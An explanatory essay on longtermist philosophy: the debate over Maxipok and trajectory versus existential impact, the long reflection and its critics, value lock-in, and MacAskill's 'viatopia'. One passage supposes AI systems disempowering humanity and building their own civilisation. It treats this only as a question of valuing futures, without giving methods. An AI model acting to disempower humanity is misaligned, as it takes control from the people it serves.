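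In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse cautions that a future with a value of 5%, or even 0.001%, would not be as bleak as it sounds. Its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed everything people have achieved so far.

Some critics reject the idea that we should always want more. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* attributes to longtermism the utilitarian principle that the right response to value is to maximise it. Someone who rejects this principle could think we should protect good things without making as many of them as possible. Someone who thinks outcomes are good or bad only for people who will exist anyway could argue that leaving a galaxy empty deprives nobody. On either view, common-sense utopia may be about as good as the future needs to be.

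These replies address the problem of scale much better than the other possible mistakes. Someone who sees no need to fill other galaxies must still decide whether digital minds can own property, whether pleasure is all that matters, and what to do about wild animals. A mistake about any of these could spoil even a future with only a hundred billion people.

Putting every future on one numerical scale assumes that any two futures can be compared, which Forethought calls "a very substantive assumption". If a world of bliss is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world of discovery, there may be no single best value, and so no way to express the value of common-sense utopia as a fraction of it.

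Uncertainty between theories makes the numbers even harder to interpret. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on a linear view, and we find all three equally plausible. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia seems about as good as a 53% chance of the best future. This calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the linear view's weight in ordinary choices to less than a billionth, because its best future had become so much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd and prefer methods that give the linear view more influence, but even these can give different answers about which option is best.

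People also disagree about whether any of this should affect what they do now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a small, distant island. A reader in the discussion thread suggests improving the ship instead, so that it reliably moves into better waters, since by Forethought's own account it will probably miss the island. In *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, another reader doubts that the answers matter yet, because aligning AI and keeping it in well-intentioned hands would be just as important whatever the best future looks like. The author replies that the answers do matter, but concedes that it is unclear how much anyone can do about them.

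MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He also worries that abstract arguments of this kind could lead people astray, and does not want anyone to abandon common sense when one recommends something that seems harmful.

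## A world government that lowers extinction risk but worsens the future

If futures in which humanity survives can be worth anything from almost nothing to nearly the best possible, an action that makes survival more likely could still do harm by making the future worse. In the Forethought paper *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

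Bostrom's Maxipok rule favours the world government. In 2003 he argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who want to maximise total well-being and are neutral about risk. He later suggested Maxipok as a rule of thumb for anyone pursuing the impartial good: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A 5% loss is far too small to count as one, so under Maxipok only the 1% risk of extinction matters, and the governments should unite. MacAskill and Assadi think uniting would be a mistake.

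### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and *K* the average value of the future if we avoid one. A catastrophe counts as 0. If *P*₀ and *K*₀ describe what happens when the governments do nothing, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ what happens when they unite, uniting changes the expected value of the future by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

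The first term is the action's existential impact, from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, from making surviving futures better or worse. If *K*₀ is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so uniting does more harm than good. The two impacts would balance if the world government removed a 5% risk of extinction.

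The result depends on the danger being temporary. If the same 1% risk returned every century and only a world government could end it, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without uniting, so uniting would be the better choice. The calculation also treats people alive today as a negligible part of the total. A 1% risk of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now living, and someone who thinks future people have weaker claims could support the world government for that reason alone.

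Nick Beckstead made the basic point before this example existed, in his 2013 *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He argued that the vast size of the future makes it very important to fulfil humanity's potential, but that reducing existential risk is only one of many ways to do so.

A single invented case can't refute a rule of thumb like Maxipok, so MacAskill and Assadi test a more precise version. Under this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long run, an action with, say, 90% of the greatest possible overall impact will also have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. If that is true, people lose very little by ignoring trajectory impact. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because rival countries can agree not to kill everyone much more easily than they can agree on which values to preserve. MacAskill and Assadi would replace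 Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

### All-or-nothing futures

Maxipok would work well if surviving futures hardly differed in value. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that possible futures cluster either near zero value or at some very high value, and that nothing we do can move a future into the gap between them. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

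If Dichotomy is true, the world government can do lasting harm only by moving some futures from the high cluster to the low one, not by making every future 5% worse. Suppose it has a 5% chance of moving futures to the low cluster. The risk of existential catastrophe is then 5%, compared with 1% if the governments do nothing, so Maxipok correctly implies that they should not unite. If the world government would not move any futures to the low cluster, the governments lose almost nothing by uniting, and Maxipok correctly implies that they should.

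A permanent dictator seems to be a counterexample to Dichotomy. Such a ruler could make the future as bad as possible, as good as possible, or anything in between. Defenders of Dichotomy therefore need a reason to think that almost no futures fall in between. They could argue that surviving societies will converge on the right values, or that there is a low upper limit on how good a future can be, but both arguments have the problems that arose for common-sense utopia.

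### Are the best uses a thousand times better?

Another argument for Dichotomy is that a few uses of resources are so good that nothing else counts for much. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If hedonism is true, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. If ordinary good uses average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones, any future in which civilisation doesn't fill space with valorium is close to worthless compared with one in which it does.

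Some people report experiences far better than ordinary life. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, said that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he sometimes felt. If "a few seconds" means five, that trade implies the bliss was about 60 million times as good as an average moment. But nobody offered either man the trade, and both were writing to convey a feeling. The survey of people's two most intense experiences suggests a much smaller gap. Ratios of two or more were common, but it takes ten doublings to reach a factor of a thousand.

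Research on perception suggests the opposite. According to the Weber–Fechner law, the intensity of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each tenfold increase in a sound's energy adds about the same loudness. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work similarly. But the law might hold only within each kind of experience, not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if both are vastly better than eating ice cream.

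We can also imagine choosing between ten years as good as the best moments of our lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of feeling neutral. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are better, or at least not clearly worse. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten good years must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best moments.

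Our imagination may be too limited for this test. Evolution also had more reason to give us intense pain than intense joy, because an animal can lose its entire chance of reproducing in a minute but can't gain anything comparable so quickly. Minds designed for happiness might not have this limit. Other theories of well-being make the question harder, since nobody knows how to compare the deepest possible appreciation of beauty with ordinary enjoyment of a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right to me because all the evidence comes from human brains.

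### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Dichotomy could be false even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else, because different groups may share the resources. Suppose that groups producing valorium control 40% of the galaxies. The future then has about 40% of the best possible value, which falls between the two clusters. If a world government's controls on culture and religion reduced these groups' share to 38%, the future would lose about 5% of its value, as in the original example. This would be a huge loss, but not an existential catastrophe.

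If thousands of groups settled space, however, their good and bad choices might average out. Every surviving future would then have about the same value, and avoiding extinction would again matter most. This argument holds only if the groups choose independently. Groups that inherited their laws and beliefs from one world government would tend to make the same mistakes, and improving those laws before settlement would raise the average.

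MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy, because averaging an all-or-nothing distribution with a more even one puts some probability on intermediate outcomes. For example, suppose uniting is worth +0.01 if Dichotomy is true and −0.04 if it is false. The governments should then unite only if they are more than 80% confident in Dichotomy.

That calculation assumes the stakes are the same either way. If Dichotomy being true would make the best future ten times as valuable, the required confidence drops to about 29%. A defender could therefore say that we should act as if Dichotomy were true even if it probably isn't. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Someone who takes seriously the view that the best uses are 1,000 times better than ordinary ones should also consider the views that they are 100,000 or 10 million times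 better. If each view is a tenth as likely as the one before but has stakes 100 times as high, it contributes ten times as much to the expected value as the one before, so the total has no finite limit.

### Do other effects wash out?

A different defence of Maxipok is that, although futures in which humanity survives vary greatly in value, we can't predictably affect which one we get. On this view, the effects of wars, dictatorships and moral movements eventually fade, while extinction is permanent. The harm from the world government would therefore also fade, but the benefit of having lowered extinction risk would last.

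Even if the harm is temporary, it outweighs the benefit if it affects more than a fifth of the future on average, because it is five times as large while it lasts. But if civilisation lasts a million years and the world government has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year, the harm would affect only about 1% of the future, and the governments should unite.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney identifies four conditions for making a valuable lasting difference. One state of the world must be significantly better than the alternative, our action must make the better state significantly more likely, that state must last once it exists, and the alternative must be one that would also have lasted. The fourth is easy to overlook. If the governments refuse to unite but a conqueror imposes the same controls 50 years later, their refusal makes little difference in the long run.

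Even if people can improve the far future, they may not know which actions would do so. Tarsney notes that experts' political predictions get much worse over five years, though they remain better than chance. He knows of no comparable data on forecasts for more than a century ahead.

Tarsney uses a mathematical model to compare two ways to spend $1 million. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, one is public health work in poor countries, which provides 10,000 extra years of healthy life on average. The other is research to prevent a pandemic that could cause an existential catastrophe. Each year, some later event might cancel the research's effect, for example by destroying the civilisation it had saved. In the version of the model where civilisation spreads through space, and with mostly cautious assumptions, the research is better if the yearly chance of such an event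 is below about 1 in 7,400. At that rate, later events would cancel half of all such effects within about 5,100 years.

Tarsney cites the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that humanity has a 50% chance of not surviving the century. This implies a risk of about 0.7% a year, some 50 times the limit. If the risk stayed that high, public health would be the better choice. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate makes the research look better, but partly because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which many people are reluctant to rely on. The model also applies to lasting improvements in institutions or values. Preventing extinction has an advantage over these only if later events are less likely to cancel its effects.

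The benefit of preventing extinction can also fade over time. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that many calculations ignore the risks civilisation will still face afterwards. If every century carries a 1% risk of extinction, civilisation will survive 99 more centuries on average. Removing only this century's risk raises the average to 100. If a world government did this but made every century 5% worse, those 100 centuries would be worth only as much as 95 ordinary ones, less than the 99 expected without it.

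Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade, often within years. One reader replied that preventing extinction has a huge long-term effect only if the risk later becomes permanently very low. People who expect this usually think settling space will make civilisation safe, but settlement could preserve institutions and ideas in the same way. Hutchinson also doubts whether intuitions about influencing the long run are reliable for a world transformed by superintelligent AI.

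### Who would replace humanity?

In his essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill answers that machine-enforced laws, ageless rulers and permanent claims to star systems could make some effects last as long as extinction. He guesses that a third of the variance in how well the future goes will be settled this century. If the future will be either excellent or worthless, with a 50% chance of each, that would be like moving the chance of an excellent future to either 79% or 21%. Even if his guess is right, people may not be able to predict which choices would help.

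MacAskill also argues that human extinction may matter less than people assume, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop a technological civilisation while Earth remained habitable. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. If the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seems. The world government's existential impact would shrink from +0.01 to +0.0025, and the government would have to remove a 20% risk of extinction to justify a 5% loss.

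These probabilities are also personal judgements, because technological intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, as far as we know, and nobody has found an alien civilisation. Expecting humans to do much better than whoever replaced them means predicting which surviving civilisation would have the better future. People who think the effects of everything except extinction fade over time claim that we can't make such predictions.

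AI takeover creates a similar problem for those who defend Maxipok with the washing-out view. AI systems that disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, so opposing them for the sake of the long-term future requires judging that this civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the washing-out view supports maximising the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives, even if machines run it, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. A critic could reply that human-run futures would resemble each other far more than they would resemble an AI-run one, but MacAskill thinks that even human-run futures probably differ dramatically in value.

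In reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1%, and the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation above 50%. A reader asked whether the first figure allows for mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might devastate other species as well as humans. Comparing these risks also requires an estimate of how much is at stake in each case. A 50% chance of an event that changes the future's value by 1% matters less than a 1% chance of losing everything. If the event changes the future's value by 5%, it matters more, provided we can influence both equally well and know which outcome to aim for.

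## The long reflection: postponing irreversible choices

If nobody knows which outcome to aim for, people could make civilisation safe first and choose later. Ord and MacAskill call this the long reflection. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord describes a strategy with three phases. Humanity would first reach "existential security", in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The second phase, working out how best to use its future, would last "as long as it needs to be". Humanity would put the answer into practice in the third.

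MacAskill favours waiting because even careful thinkers make terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle thought deeply about ethics and still defended slavery. MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines 10 billion people spending 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, debating what is valuable. They would have much better technology than we do and almost no risk of extinction. For a civilisation that might last a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life.

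### What people would have to postpone

The long reflection would mainly ban settling other star systems. Passages from *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) extend the ban to genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to adopt new biological forms. People would also have to avoid locking in the values of powerful AI. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even if moral truths exist for them to find. He would let AI systems produce arguments but have people judge them, and would transfer decisions to the systems gradually, if at all.

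Ord would limit enforcement to the "bare minimum" of binding international rules that could stop one or two countries from jeopardising everyone's future. He worries that a single world state might become totalitarian or fix bad values permanently. But even a minimal ban on launching probes would have to be extremely reliable, because one launch could break it permanently. Suppose 200 governments and companies could each launch probes. For the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, each one's chance of breaking it in any given year would have to be below about 1 in 19 million.

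*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) argues that the ban could unravel long before that. If the first group to settle the galaxy gains an enormous advantage, a selfish group has reason to go early. Everyone else can foresee this, so they have even less reason to wait. Ord said on the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020) podcast that slowing technology is extremely difficult and that he did not recommend trying. That view fits his plan only if humanity becomes much better at coordinating during the first phase.

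The reflection would also need a rule for deciding when to end. Suppose that 20 blocs of countries each have an independent 90% chance of approving a plan for the future. If the plan needs unanimous approval, it has a 12% chance of passing. If it needs 15 of the 20, the chance is about 99%, but up to five blocs could have to accept a permanent decision they opposed. Ord wants a consensus that people would still accept a thousand years later, and admits that political debate today falls far below this standard.

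### Can safety come first?

Stocker doubts that people could make civilisation safe without first taking some of the decisions they meant to postpone. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, which could be very hard to undo. People might also enhance their intelligence to reflect better, but whether to change human nature is one of the main questions for the reflection. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes that if reducing risk and keeping moral options open always conflict to some extent, it may make no sense to put one before the other.

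This is a good objection to dividing the future into three separate phases, but some routes to safety close off far fewer options than others. Countries can leave an arms control treaty more easily than they could leave a world state, and people can stop using an AI adviser more easily than they can reverse a change to every child's brain. People could therefore compare safety measures by how hard they would be to undo.

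The decisions that made civilisation safe could also bias the debate. Stocker imagines that people reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. Philosophers whose society depended on this might be reluctant to conclude that those systems had mattered, much as Aristotle defended the slavery around him.

Faster thinking might shorten the wait. Minds that ran 1,000 times as fast as ours, like Hanson's ems, could do 10,000 years of thinking in ten. Stocker considers a more extreme version, in which a planet-sized computer could take about a millionth of a second to repeat all the mental computation of everyone who has ever lived. People would have much less reason to break a ban that lasted only a few years. But somebody would first have to build such minds, which is itself a momentous choice, and ordinary people might be unable to check their conclusions. It is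 also unclear whether more computation would reliably produce better ethics.

### Popper, Berlin and Nozick on utopia

Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) gives the classic warning against plans for an ideal society. He argued that rebuilding a society from one blueprint requires strong central power in the hands of a few people. This harms many others, so the rulers suppress complaints, including those that would have shown them the plan was failing. They also change so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper preferred "piecemeal" reform, in which people choose an urgent problem, try a limited remedy and correct it if it goes wrong.

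Popper's reasoning partly supports the long reflection, which has no blueprint. He wanted small reforms because people can learn from small mistakes but can't correct irreversible ones. Ord makes the same point about existential risks, where trial and error fails because people may not recover from the first error. But Popper's warning about power applies to whoever enforces the waiting. A worldwide ban lasting thousands of years is also a very large plan that nobody can test on a small scale first.

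Isaiah Berlin doubted that there is a perfect society to find. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argues that real goods conflict. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and strict justice can leave no room for mercy. We have to choose between such goods, and we lose something valuable whatever we choose. Stocker adds Berlin's example of classical and Christian ideals, which people have failed to reconcile for two thousand years.

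If Berlin is right, no amount of debate will produce one correct answer. That undermines MacAskill's hope that different moral views will converge, but not the whole proposal, because he and Ord each have a fallback. Ord would accept the best achievable compromise. MacAskill suggests that part of civilisation could pursue art and ordinary flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss. People would still need time to negotiate such a compromise before anyone made it impossible, though probably much less than 10,000 years.

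Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people differ too much for any one community to be best for everyone. He proposes a framework in which people form communities, try to persuade others to join, and leave if they don't like the results. A commune could ban private property and a monastery could require silence, provided nobody had to stay. Communities that failed would lose their members, so people would learn what worked without anyone having designed it.

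Nozick's framework suggests that humanity doesn't need to agree on the good life before acting, which counts against a long debate with a single conclusion. It also suggests a better way to reflect, because people would learn more from trying many ways of life than from arguing about them. But the right to leave a community does little for a child who knows nothing else, a person designed to want to stay, or an animal. Somebody also has to protect that right and stop one community from conquering the rest. If communities could settle other star systems before agreeing on these protections, a cruel one could move beyond anyone's reach, so Nozick's framework also requires postponing some irreversible choices.

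### The lock-in paradox

A society that wants to keep its future open has to lock in some rules, because if it allows everything, it also allows someone to take over and abolish all alternatives. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. In a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says we must lock in some institutions "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values". His examples include protection for free speech and international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from controlling a market.

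Existing constitutions contain rules of this kind. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, however large the majority in favor. Such a clause takes away one choice to protect many others. But a rule that nobody can change also preserves any mistakes in it. A rule that protected only human dignity, for example, might leave digital minds with no claim to protection.

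A society could reduce this danger by fixing how it decides rather than what it decides. An article in Prospect supports securing "meta-values", such as a commitment to moral exploration, rather than any particular political, sexual or religious morality. These are still values, and some people reject them. Schliesser (2023) argues in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that promoting a plurality of values is different from accepting deep disagreement, which would include tolerating closed-minded people who don't want to explore. A religious community might think it wrong to treat its faith as an open question for 10,000 years. Schliesser also objects that longtermists presume to legislate for humanity although nobody, living or future, has authorised them.

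Schliesser's objection about authority is a reason to seek wide consent for any permanent rule, but not a reason to do nothing. If no one makes rules, the people who settle space or design AI first will decide for everyone, and they have no more authority than the philosophers.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson, who also doubts that machines would keep stable values, thinks the long reflection could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. For example, nobody decided to reorganise the world around cars, but undoing it now would mean rebuilding thousands of cities. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger control than preventing nuclear war, and whoever had this control would in effect be a world government.

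After generations in a static world devoted to discussing values, many people would also come to see that world as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block any proposal to do so, and Hanson sees a real possibility that it would last for ever. This would clearly be lock-in on the probability definition, but it might not be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, since people could change course at any time, even though they never would.

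The ban could be much narrower. It could cover only acts that nobody could reverse, such as sending out probes too fast to catch, and still let cities, languages and customs change. Hanson can answer that reversibility is a matter of degree, so people would constantly dispute where to draw the line. But a ban on clear cases can be useful even if the borderline ones remain disputed.

The power needed to enforce a ban depends on what is banned. Accelerating a 1 kg probe to 99% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as 130 one-megaton bombs release, which would be hard to hide. A slower probe would be easier to hide, but a faster one could overtake it. But someone in a single building could edit embryos or train an AI with fixed goals. To prevent that, inspectors would have to watch laboratories and computers all over the world. I therefore think Hanson's objection is fairly weak against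 a ban on interstellar launches and much stronger against a ban on creating new kinds of minds.

Defenders can also point out that competition without rules could lock in the future, through a race for star systems or selection for minds that do nothing but work. Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they will converge much faster if a central power regulates it. He also doubts that deliberation by experts has changed values much in the past. If he is right, the long reflection would create the risks of central power for little benefit. Neither side can measure these risks. Several bodies that check each other, with powers that expire, would be less dangerous than one permanent authority, but they would find it harder to enforce anything.

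### What waiting would cost

Delay would forfeit only a tiny share of resources. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that we lose about one part in five billion of the reachable universe with each year of delay, because space is expanding. A wait of 10,000 years would therefore lose about one part in 500,000, and a wait of a million years about one part in 5,000.

The dangers that remain during the wait matter much more. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century for natural disasters, 10,000 years would bring a 1% risk of existential catastrophe, unless technology lowered it. That is 5,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion. The danger Hanson describes could be larger still. Suppose that going ahead without reflection achieves 10% of the best possible value, going ahead after reflection achieves 20%, and a reflection that never ends achieves almost nothing. Even with the 1% risk of catastrophe,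 waiting is better if the chance that reflection never ends is below about 49%. If reflection raised the value only from 10% to 11%, the limit would be about 8%.

These figures leave out the people who live through the wait. Stocker asks why some 500 generations should give up new technologies for people further removed from them than we are from the builders of the Pyramids. He quotes the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who condemned turning living people into pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on some day. Berlin admired Herzen and shared this fear, because the sacrifices are certain but the ideal may never arrive. If the ban covered treatments for ageing, people who died waiting would have strong complaints on any view that compares individual claims one by one.

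Delay would do the most harm to those already suffering. If people kept slaughtering land animals at the 2024 rate for 10,000 years, they would kill about 880 trillion. The proposal doesn't require the slaughter to continue, because a society that closes its factory farms can reopen them. MacAskill suggests that people might fix poverty and other particularly bad problems before the reflection begins. The hard cases are reforms that relieve suffering but can't be undone, such as redesigning wild species so that fewer of their young starve.

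In an article that MichaelA quotes, Lukas Gloor argues that people who mainly want to prevent suffering gain less from keeping options open than it may seem. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway, so most expected suffering comes from futures in which such people never gain control. This is a good reason not to leave all work on s-risks to a later, wiser generation. The argument is weaker if careful people could still overlook suffering, for example because they don't know which machines can feel.

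### Smaller measures

A society could try some of this without a worldwide pause. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists several potential measures, which it says have not been deeply vetted. One is to make major new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they end unless renewed.

His example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent settlement started five years later, and the settlement came into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent settlement capped any member's share at 40%. A joint project to build advanced AI could also start under interim terms, so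 that the countries ahead at the beginning did not set the terms permanently.

Expiry dates keep open the possibility of better rules, but renewal can become routine. The British Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 for only three years, and has renewed it ever since. In 2006, the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 temporary surveillance powers it had created after the attacks of September 2001. Expiry dates are still useful over long periods, even when each renewal is likely. If a law needs renewal every ten years and has a 95% chance each time, it has about a 60% chance of surviving a century and a 0.6% chance of surviving a thousand years. This assumes that its beneficiaries can't use the law to raise the chance of renewal, as a dictator would. Expiry dates are dangerous for rules that prevent catastrophe, such as a ban on biological weapons, which could lapse because a parliament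 is deadlocked.

Another measure is a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. MacAskill thinks one country or company could use resources within the solar system to become more powerful than everyone else. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract there. A ban would leave time to agree on how to divide star systems. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is an encouraging precedent because it froze existing territorial claims without deciding which were valid. However, asteroids might be far more profitable than Antarctica has been so far.

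An end date could also turn a moratorium into a race to prepare. If claims became legal on 1 January 2100, whoever had the most rockets ready would take the most. The ban should therefore end when countries agree on how to divide space rather than on a fixed date, although this gives anyone who likes the ban a reason to block agreement. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* warns that a treaty written now could be worse than one that superintelligent AI might help us write later. This objection applies more strongly to a permanent division of space than to a pause.

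Dividing control of advanced AI would keep open the question of who governs. Several countries might run a project jointly, with no member able on its own to change the system's goals or use it for military purposes. The arrangement could fail if members colluded, if one secretly copied the system, or if a less careful rival outside the project overtook it. Requiring every member to approve each use would also be risky in an emergency. But unlike a worldwide ban on new minds, divided control could begin with the few groups able to build the most capable systems.

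### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, "viatopia". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes this as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares reaching it to moving to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, which helps wherever you later decide to go.

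Viatopia has no fixed final state, unlike a utopia, but it gives society a general direction, which Popper's piecemeal reform does not. MacAskill thinks piecemeal reform will not be enough when superintelligent AI arrives, because many huge problems will come at once and people will have to decide which to solve first. He provisionally proposes that society pursue things that would help with almost any aim, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also proposes that it preserve a wide range of possible futures, help people reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time.

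Because viatopia does not require a general pause, it avoids much of Hanson's objection. People could keep changing their societies and relieving suffering. But it is harder to tell whether a society has reached viatopia. Wealth and technology help a tyrant as much as a democracy, so a society could score well on half the list and still be heading for a terrible future.

The goals can also conflict. MacAskill asks whether we should speed up AI to cure disease and create abundance, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He lists both abundance and low risk but doesn't rank them, so the list does not yet settle this question. He also wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which brings back the lock-in paradox because the same stability would make them hard to correct if they turned out to be flawed.
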